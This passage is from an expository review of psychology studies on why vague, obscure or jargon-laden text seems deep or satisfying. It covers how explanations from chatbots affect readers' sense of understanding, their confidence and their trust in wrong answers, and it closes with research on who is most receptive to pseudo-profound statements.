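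Listeners expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. If someone asks when the next train to Manchester leaves, "at 5:16" is a better answer than "after five", because the listener can conclude more from it. It is also better than "22 minutes after 4:54", which gives the same information but takes more work to understand. So vagueness and needless difficulty normally count against a speaker. If a stranger with no particular authority talks in a confused way, people soon stop trying to follow.

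Trust changes this, because a reader who is already confident that an author has something important to say will assume that a more difficult text offers more insight. Sperber's example is a girl called Lucy, whose teacher tells her that cucumbers are 95% water. She thinks of water as a liquid, and cucumbers don't flow, so she can't see how the claim could be true. She believes it anyway and keeps thinking about it, which is right, since there is a good explanation that she will learn later. An adult reading an obscure philosopher may reason the same way about a claim that has no good explanation.

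Obscure statements also leave room for readers to confirm what they already believe about the author. In another of Sperber's examples, a fortune-teller tells a client that she sees a tall man, a bird and suffering loved ones. The client is amazed, because the whole family fell ill after a New Year's Eve dinner and the man who sold them the turkey was very tall. Like Forer's students, the client supplies the details but credits someone else with the insight. This makes the next vague statement more credible, and the process can keep escalating among a group of admirers.

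This argument draws on everyday cases, not an experiment, and it depends on the reader already trusting the source. Pennycook and colleagues gave participants anonymous sentences, and many people still found them deep. The university running the study may have lent the sentences some authority, but nobody had spent years learning to trust their author.

### Brain scans and a meaningless equation

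Experiments that add irrelevant technical material to ordinary text come closer to a test. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some explanations also included a claim that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This claim identifies a brain region but doesn't explain the overestimate.

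All groups rated the good explanations higher than the circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course, but not among 48 experts. The experts also rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was added.

Later results are mixed. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations, but adding a brain scan image made no further difference. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, had less success reproducing the result in a lecture course. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the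 explanation described above, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The irrelevant sentence hardly raised ratings of the circular explanation and seems to have lowered ratings of the good one. The raters were science students judging a single item in a lecture on good scientific practice, so they may have been unusually critical. Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study with 430 people and all 18 of the original findings. There, the added neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. They also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The effect is probably real for people who don't know the field, but it is small and varies with the audience.

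Obscure wording probably does not explain why people find neuroscience explanations satisfying. "Brain scans indicate that this happens because of the frontal lobe" is not hard to understand. A reader may like it because it sounds scientific or seems to complete the explanation. In a study of 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that longer explanations were more satisfying and that neuroscience added to satisfaction independently of length.

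Mathematics is a better test because many readers can't follow it. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Everyone read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson adapted a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which gave an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects", and added it to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The original abstracts didn't mention sequential effects or contain anything the symbols could stand for.

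Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher, on average, they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
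| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience of reading research didn't make people less impressed. Those who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have made people less impressed, though Eriksson points out that the groups could differ in other ways. Participants also reported their own degrees, and they were paid fifty cents for the task.

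Eriksson mentions Sperber's guru effect as a possible explanation, but the added sentence contained both an obscure equation and a plain-English statement that the researchers had developed a mathematical model. Somebody who can't judge an equation might reasonably give credit for what looks like additional work. Adding the same sentence without the equation would show how much of the 4.7 points came from the part readers couldn't understand.

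### Long words that backfire

Difficult wording can also lower a reader's opinion of the writer. Daniel Oppenheimer showed this in his 2006 paper *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity*. He replaced many of the words in personal statements from applicants to a graduate programme with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit the applicants whose statements had the longer words. In another experiment, he gave people one of two translations of a passage by Descartes. Those who read the more complicated translation thought the author less intelligent, even if they knew it was Descartes.

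The Descartes result is a problem for Sperber's account, which implies that readers should give such a renowned author the benefit of the doubt. But readers could probably work out what both translations meant. Once readers understand a sentence, they can see that shorter words would have been enough and blame the writer for not using them. Readers with no mathematics can't judge Eriksson's equation this way, because they can't put it into plain language. So difficulty seems to hurt a text when readers can see that it is needless, and it may help when they can't tell.

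### Easy words and a hard meaning

One way to reconcile the two sets of findings is to separate how easily people read the words from how easily they work out the meaning. Schwarz and colleagues similarly distinguish variables that affect how easily people perceive something from variables that affect how easily they identify its meaning. A pseudo-profound statement is easy to read because its grammar is correct and its words are mostly familiar, but readers have difficulty saying what it means. On this account, the ease of reading makes the statement feel right, and readers take the difficulty of interpreting it as a sign of depth.

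If that is how it works, chatbots can easily produce the effect. Their prose is grammatical and orderly, so it feels easy to read whether or not it has any substance.

Some existing results fit this explanation. Evans and colleagues found that people considered nonsense physics much less profound than New Age nonsense. Both lack a clear meaning, but the New Age words are easier for most people. People also saw little depth in plain facts, such as the one about enjoying music, which have easy words and a clear meaning. Littrell found that people rate pseudo-profound statements lower after explaining their reasons. This fits too, since explaining would make it harder to mistake confusion for depth.

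None of this is strong evidence, because the texts also differ in subject. Physics may sound less profound than cosmic wholeness even in easy words, and a remark about enjoying music is trivial as well as clear. Among the random sentences, "The future explains irrational facts" has some of the plainest vocabulary and was among the five people rated lowest. This suggests that spiritual associations matter at least as much as familiarity.

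A bigger problem for the idea that difficulty adds depth is that people rated real motivational quotations as deeper than random sentences. If the idea were right, the sentences that nobody can work out should have an advantage. Perhaps readers are more impressed by a little difficulty they can overcome, as in the line about the river cutting through rock, than by difficulty they can't, but that would be a different theory.

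A direct test would vary the difficulty of the words and the clarity of the meaning separately, while keeping the subject the same. The sentences might look like this:

| | Clear meaning | No clear meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | Silence calms the busy mind | Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena |
| Rare words | Quietude becalms the harried intellect | Totality becalms illimitable noumena |

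Participants would rate how deep each sentence seemed and how hard it was to understand, while the researchers timed their reading. If the reconciliation is right, sentences without a clear meaning should seem deeper in familiar words than in rare ones. They should also seem deeper than clear sentences in familiar words, especially to people who report struggling to understand them. If sentences without a clear meaning seemed just as deep in rare words, easy reading would not be part of the explanation. If the people who gave the highest depth ratings were those who said they had understood the sentence immediately, they would be finding a meaning in it, as Dalton thinks, rather than mistaking difficulty for depth.

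### Stories and poems by language models

Much of the appeal of fiction by language models seems to come from how easy it is to read. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that these models tend to produce kitsch. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they describe kitsch as competent but conventional work that appeals to stock emotions. They connect its popularity with the hedonic fluency model, a psychological theory that people like things more the more easily they can process them.

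Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarise the theme of each story in under twenty words and then write a new story from that summary without seeing the original. In one of the originals, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench and remembers shouting his daughter's name across a playground while other parents picked up their children and hurried away. In the model's version, a man called Sam is in a dark room with a whiskey bottle in one hand and his dead daughter's stuffed lion in the other. It ends with "a flicker of resolve" and the thought that he might honour her memory by changing.

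In a pilot study, 60 people judged which story in each pair was kitschier, using their own idea of the word, and chose the model's story 50.7% of the time. Their written definitions varied widely, so in the main study 101 people each picked one of four definitions before rating five pairs, without knowing who had written each story.

| Definition of kitsch | People | Judgements that the model's story was kitschier |
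|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All | 101 | 59.5% |

The overall figure isn't very informative because it depends on how many people chose each definition. The result is clear in the rows for emotional charge and ease, which match the scholarly idea of kitsch. Readers also enjoyed the model's story more in 67% of judgements, and this preference was similar whichever definition they had chosen. Among people who defined kitsch as easy reading, the chance of preferring the model's story was 80% when they judged it kitschier and 52% when they judged the human story kitschier. The hedonic fluency model would predict this difference, but the data come from only 17 people, and nobody varied the ease of the stories experimentally.

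Kitsch differs from pseudo-profundity. The story about Sam is easy to paraphrase, and a reader knows what happened to his daughter. So the experiment supports the idea that people enjoy easy, conventional prose, but it doesn't show that they admire prose with no clear meaning. Klinge and colleagues asked which story people enjoyed, and a reader might well enjoy Sam's story more while finding Tom's deeper. The researchers themselves warn others in their field that asking people what they like is not enough to measure artistic value.

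Readers preferred accessible writing even in poetry, in a study by Porter and Machery (2024) that Klinge and colleagues describe. The study compared poems by ChatGPT 3.5 with poems by human poets. Readers liked the ChatGPT poems more because the poems were more straightforward and accessible. Readers were also more likely to think that a human had written them. For example, one imitation of Byron plainly describes a beautiful woman "with eyes that shine like stars above" who is sad because nobody returns her love.

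## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

A person can judge a text sensibly and still be wrong about what they learned from it. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answer about how vaccines work may feel ready to explain the process to a friend, then find after one sentence that they can't. The feeling of understanding matters because people often stop asking questions once they have it.

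### Rating, explaining and rating again

Most people think they understand how a zipper works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. It shrinks when people try to explain how the thing works.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, saying how each step led to the next. After that they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

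People gave lower ratings after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't be the only cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People may also think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, according to the review *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*.

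### Explaining an unrelated thing

The usual account of the illusion is that explaining a zipper exposes the gaps in what one knows about zippers. If so, explaining a zipper shouldn't change how well people think they understand helicopters. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The table shows the average ratings before and after, on a seven-point scale.

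| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing they explained | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| The five things they did not explain | 3.99 → 3.45 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
| Control group, all six things | – | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

Explaining one device lowered people's average rating of how well they understood the others. The result was similar in the third experiment, which mixed devices with natural events and economic questions. For example, people who had explained how snow forms claimed to know less about zippers.

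Discovering particular gaps is only part of the reason people's ratings of their own understanding fall. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who fail to explain one thing start to doubt their knowledge in general. Explaining doesn't account for the whole fall, since the control group's ratings also fell, by about half as much in Experiment 2. People might also have interpreted "understanding" more strictly after being asked for a causal chain. The researchers tried to prevent this in the later experiments by defining the word before both ratings, and the ratings still fell. Uneven dropout could also have affected the results, because fewer people finished the explaining task than the copying task (119 against 145 in Experiment 3).

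This limits what researchers can conclude from asking people to explain an answer back. People's confidence will probably fall somewhat even if the answer was excellent. To find out whether a particular kind of text gives a false sense of understanding, researchers have to test whether people's ratings of their own understanding fall further after explaining that text than after explaining another.

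### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, made comparisons of this kind in nine experiments with 6,698 people. They started with circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. For example, some candy gives off light when crushed, and the circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". In one version with jargon, the cause was that "charged leptons collide".

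The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced some of its words with jargon, keeping the length about the same. They did the same with minimal explanations, which gave part of a mechanism, and with complete ones, which went through the steps. Separate groups of more than 700 people rated each type on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the jargon changed the average rating.

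| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Adding jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Even with jargon, circular explanations scored lower than complete explanations in plain words, at about 3.5 compared with about 4.4.

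Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice that a plain circular explanation is missing something, but assume that a technical term supplies it when one is added. In a later experiment, they asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made it seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted statistically for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer sound more like an expert, but that can't be the whole reason for the rise, because it had the same effect on complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

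Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when the researchers invented it. They tested invented words because real jargon might have added information. For example, an explanation that blames scented candles for bladder cancer mentions "base excision repair", a real process that a biologist could look into. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis". The result also held when they presented the explanations as social media posts and dropped the questions about jargon, which might have drawn attention to it.

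Cruz and Lombrozo point out that someone who doesn't know a term may reasonably expect that experts do, and treat the term as a placeholder for the experts' knowledge. That is a good reason to trust "hydrolysis", but the same habit led people to accept "dryholysis", which no expert could explain.

### Explaining back as a corrective

Two of the Princeton experiments tested ways to undo the effect. In one, 1,026 people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question about it, and rated the explanation again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer to the question. In the other, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena.

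Both tasks cut the advantage of jargon by roughly half. Based on the paper's coefficients, the advantage fell from about 1.0 to 0.5 points after the follow-up question and from about 1.1 to 0.5 after people wrote explanations. In the writing task, satisfaction fell by 0.42 for the explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without, so the result isn't just the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found.

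In the studies by Littrell and others, explaining lowered ratings of pseudo-profound statements but not of scientific nonsense. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Princeton findings, because the tasks were different. Littrell's participants had to explain the reasons for their ratings, while those at Princeton had to explain how a phenomenon comes about. A reader could defend a high rating by saying that the text sounds like real physics, but that wouldn't help them explain why candy lights up.

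The participants who wrote explanations also predicted how highly another person would rate them. Before writing, they predicted higher ratings if the text they had read contained jargon. 421 other people then rated the explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected the writers to overestimate their ratings after reading jargon, but the writers underestimated them in every condition. So jargon made people more confident in their ability to explain, but not overconfident by this measure.

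An unplanned analysis did find a problem with people's predictions of how their explanations would be rated. It used a subsample of 374 people who wrote good explanations. Only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. Among people whose explanations had lost the jargon, predictions made before writing barely correlated with the ratings they later received (.06). After writing, the correlation rose to .16, which is still weak, but it reached only .30 for people who had read plain explanations. Apparently, jargon had made people feel able to give an explanation they couldn't reproduce, and trying to write it helped them notice.

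### The same words from a chatbot and on a page

In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) tested whether getting an explanation from a chatbot adds to the illusion. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work, and prepared an answer to each with ChatGPT-4.5. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and got the prepared answers. A second group read the same answers on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third got no text. All the students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

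The chatbot group's ratings fell the most. On a seven-point scale, they fell 0.54 points more than in the group that read the same text (p = .030) and 0.90 points more than in the group with no text. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the group that read the text on screen. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the experiment, reports that these explanations were also less accurate.

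The design is neat because the text is identical. But a larger fall can come from a higher first rating or a lower second one. The chatbot group wrote worse explanations, so some of its members may have given a lower second rating because they recognised that they had done badly. The comparison between the chatbot and the screen also needs repeating because each group had only about 34 students.

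A much larger project points to worse learning but not to a stronger illusion of understanding. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had people learn about a topic with either a chatbot or a web search and then write advice for someone else. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that the chatbot users felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. According to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the project included seven experiments with 10,462 participants, and learning was shallower even when the core facts were the same.

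In one experiment, 1,501 other people judged the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports. But the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and people affected by the results might use a chatbot more carefully.

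The two projects' findings conflict less than they seem to. Web search involves finding and combining several pages, so people may rightly feel they learned more from it than from a chatbot's summary. They could still overrate how much they learned from the summary. In both projects, the chatbot users wrote something worse than the comparison group did.

### Guessing one's score on a logic test

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans twenty logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. On average, they guessed that they had solved 16.5 problems, but they had solved 12.98. People who took the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT probably helped.

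Most of the gap of three and a half points was there before anyone had read an answer, so ChatGPT's explanations did not produce most of it. When the researchers asked people beforehand how they would do with the AI's help, the average prediction was 15.96. Reading twenty sets of answers raised the estimate by only about half a point.

Participants seem to have been wrong mainly about the AI. They estimated afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 over a hundred runs. If they had been right about ChatGPT, their guesses about themselves would have been reasonable. With a model that solved nearly every problem, their guess of 16.5 for themselves might even have been too low. The result is therefore better evidence about trust in a particular model than about a feeling of understanding.

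Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor indicator of whether they were right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21).

The first study had no control group of its own. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study of 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers also offered participants a bonus for guessing their scores correctly. The AI users again did better than the others and again overestimated their scores, so carelessness probably isn't the reason. In Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, one of the researchers proposes that chatbots should ask users to explain their reasoning. This is close to what worked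 at Princeton, but neither study tested it.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants were high school graduates, and the questions were hard ones from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

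The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, a separately written argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who decided by coin toss which answers to accept would have a false trust rate of about 50%.

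| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but by their own definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers (58.0% rather than 54.2%) and many more right ones. With about a hundred judgements of wrong answers per condition, the difference in wrong answers accepted is about four judgements, which could easily be chance. The advantage of showing both sides is larger, but it also needs to be tested with a bigger sample.

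Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with time, or could not solve the problem. The next table gives the percentage of correct judgements for each level of familiarity, followed by the false trust rate.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0 / 29.2 | 47.4 / 51.0 | 46.7 / 54.3 |
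| One-sided argument | 76.9 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 37.3 | 51.2 / 53.6 |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5 / 28.6 | 64.0 / 35.7 | 56.7 / 45.9 |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2 / 21.4 | 51.8 / 44.9 | 57.0 / 48.1 |
| Full reasoning | 63.6 / 33.3 | 61.7 / 41.3 | 58.9 / 43.9 |

People who knew the solution did well without an explanation. Those who could not solve the problem did worse than chance without an explanation, and a one-sided argument hardly lowered their false trust. They did best with the full reasoning and slightly worse with arguments on both sides. Dividing 25 people by familiarity leaves small groups, especially the group that knew the answer, so the results are weak evidence for the exact order of the explanation types.

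Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they couldn't show how the first model reached its answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often (87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't) but judged it correctly less often (56% compared with 67%).

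Many studies measure only the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how machine learning models reach decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The explanations raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, but the researchers did not test whether people understood the charts better. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues that did test understanding. After reading explanations of an AI system's decisions, users felt that they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

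### Learners who judged themselves well

AI doesn't always make people overconfident. Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, had 273 University of Maryland students read six passages and then study them again before a multiple-choice test. One group reread the passages, another had a ChatGPT-written study guide beside each passage, and a third had the same guide with twenty key words or phrases missing, each with four options to choose from.

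Neither guide improved overall test scores compared with rereading, though students enjoyed both guides more. Only the guide with blanks made students less overconfident about how they would do. Filling in blanks resembles answering the follow-up questions at Princeton, since both require readers to produce an answer, and they can notice when they don't know it. A chatbot could ask such questions as easily as it writes summaries.

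In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted their scores on a six-item test. They underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 points with an ordinary AI assistant, but the underestimates did not differ significantly among the study's five groups. Programmers also seem to notice when they have understood less. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 programmers rated how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a language model. Twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher, three rated their understanding of the AI-assisted code higher, and 18 rated the two the same. In interviews, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well.

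These people were doing tasks that gave them some feedback. A student knows a test is coming, and a programmer may have to change the code later. Someone who asks a chatbot what a dream means has no comparable way to check their understanding.

### Whether any of these studies isolates vagueness

An empty answer might make people feel they understand because it is easy to read, because they find any explanation more reassuring than none, or because they don't notice that it lacks specific content. Only the third is an effect of vagueness, and none of the experiments isolates it.

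In the main Princeton result, substituting jargon made circular explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, so ease of reading can't explain it. Palod et al. and Truss et al. compared answers or charts with and without an explanation, so they measured the effect of having an explanation. Aslanov and Felmer gave both reading groups the same text, so vagueness can't have caused the difference between the groups. Readers in Melumad and Yun's experiment preferred the less generic advice, but that advice was also longer and more factual.

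The Princeton comparison of circular with complete explanations comes closest to testing vagueness. When the explanations contained no jargon, circular ones scored about 2.8 for satisfaction and complete ones about 4.4, which suggests that people do mark down missing content when jargon doesn't hide it. But the complete explanations were also about three times as long. And a circular explanation isn't necessarily vague. The one about candles says that they change how bladder cells replicate, which is specific enough to be false.

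One of the minimal explanations, the candle text, is a better example of vagueness. It attributes the cancer to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes", a phrase that would fit almost any cause of any disease. The minimal explanations contained no jargon, yet their satisfaction ratings averaged about 3.9, more than a point above the circular ones. That average also covers two other topics, and the ratings came from a separate group of people, so the candle text alone may not have scored as well. To test whether readers are less satisfied without the detail, researchers could compare it with a text of the same length that names the chemicals and describes what they do to the cells.

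## Surveys of who is most receptive

The students in Pennycook and colleagues' first study differed widely in how deep they found the random sentences, which average ratings don't show. Researchers have since looked for what people who give high ratings have in common, mostly by giving participants the same sentences along with other tests and correlating the scores. There is much less evidence on whether the results also predict who will be impressed by a chatbot's vague answer.

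### Forty-six experiments combined

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis that Geraldy Sepúlveda-Páez and four colleagues published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* in 2025. According to PsyPost, it covers 46 experiments from 26 articles, with more than 13,600 participants. People with higher receptivity scores tended to do worse on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and arithmetic, with the strongest link for cognitive reflection. They also tended to have more faith in intuition and to believe more in religion, the paranormal and conspiracies. One of the most robust links was with ratings of motivational quotations, which again suggests that a good part of a receptivity score reflects a general tendency to rate statements generously.

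PsyPost reports the directions of these links but no pooled correlations. It says their strength varied between studies but not by how much, so the sizes have to come from single studies. In *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) had 672 people rate how profound they found four AI-generated sentences, such as "A formless void serves the mechanics of destiny". People with higher IQs tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −.28).

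With a correlation of that size, many intelligent people still like the sentences. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 41 in 100 people with above-average IQs would rate the nonsense higher than the average person does, compared with 59 in 100 people with below-average IQs. For someone with an IQ of 130, the chance would be about 28%. The true correlation may be a little stronger, because four sentences measure a person's receptivity only roughly.

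For comparison, *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) combined 145 samples and found a correlation of −.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracies. The correlation between reflective thinking and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements is probably somewhat stronger, since single studies usually put it between −.25 and −.4. But critics have questioned the reliability of both the receptivity scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test also depends on arithmetic, so a reflective person can fail it.

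Most of the data come from Canada and the United States. *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues, with 596 and 433 adults, that also found the link with verbal ability in Slovak. These samples all come from North America or Europe, so they can't be used to test Dalton's suggestion that people who rate the sentences highly think in a more "Eastern" way. Translation is also a problem because much of the effect of a word like "wholeness" probably comes from its associations, which a dictionary equivalent may not share.

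### Seeing patterns in coin tosses

Some people may find meaning in random sentences for the same reason that they find patterns in other random things. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding meaning in the clouds*, tested this in three experiments with 627 Americans, using four tasks:

- **Coin tosses:** People rated how far random sequences of heads and tails seemed predetermined.
- **Paintings:** They rated how much of a pattern they saw in works by Jackson Pollock.
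- **Snowy pictures:** They said whether images of pure visual noise contained an object.
- **Food additives:** They read whether twenty fictional patients had eaten an additive and whether they had a disease, then judged whether the additive affected the disease. In the cases that count here, it had no effect.

The table shows how seeing a pattern that wasn't there correlated with receptivity and discernment. The middle column allows for differences in cognitive reflection.

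| Task | Receptivity | Receptivity, allowing for reflection | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | .35 | .30 | −.21 |
| Paintings | .30 | .29 | −.17 (not significant) |
| Snowy pictures | .26 | .21 | −.15 |
| Food additives | .42 | .36 | −.23 |

These correlations are about as large as the ones with IQ, and controlling for how reflective people are hardly changes them. So a careful reasoner who tends to see patterns may still be receptive. A general habit of saying yes doesn't explain the result, because people who spotted objects that really were in the pictures were no more receptive (a correlation of .02). People who saw more pattern in Victor Vasarely's geometric paintings were slightly less receptive (−.23).

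The links with discernment are weaker, because people who saw false patterns also rated real quotations a little higher. The food additive result, the largest of the four, may partly reflect trouble reading tables, since people who misjudged additives that did affect the disease were also more receptive (.27). Walker and colleagues point out that a third trait, such as a readiness to make strong judgements on little evidence, could lead people both to see false patterns and to give high ratings.

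### Bluffers and people who misjudge themselves

In *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, Littrell and two colleagues report that people who more often bluff to impress or persuade others are easier to mislead with several kinds of false or empty statement. They ran three studies with 826 people, and the result held after they allowed for cognitive ability and thinking style. The saying in the title implies instead that people who often talk nonsense are good at recognising it.

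Čavojová and colleagues found the same in Slovakia, where frequent persuasive bluffers were worse at telling pseudo-profound statements from real sayings. However, people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a manipulative personality trait, bluffed more but were better at telling them apart. Both findings rely on people's own reports of how often they bluff, which may be inaccurate.

Receptive people also seem to be worse at judging their own performance. *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (Hedrih, 2023) describes two studies by Tim George and Marta Mielicki, each with 100 people. In the first, participants predicted how well they would do at puzzles that asked for a word connecting several others, some of which had no solution. Highly receptive people predicted their performance no better than if they had guessed, and had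 trouble telling which puzzles were solvable. They also thought of fewer new uses for an everyday object but overestimated how creative they had been.

In the Slovak studies, the people who were worst at spotting nonsense overestimated their scores the most and tended to think they were better at it than others. Part of that pattern arises because someone who scores near the bottom has little room to guess too low. George and Mielicki's second study mostly avoids this problem, because receptive people did as well as everyone else on verbal analogies and a memory task but still tended to overestimate their results. If the finding holds in larger samples, a general warning that some people fall for empty talk may not help much, because those people will assume it is about somebody else.

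### From rating sentences to using a chatbot

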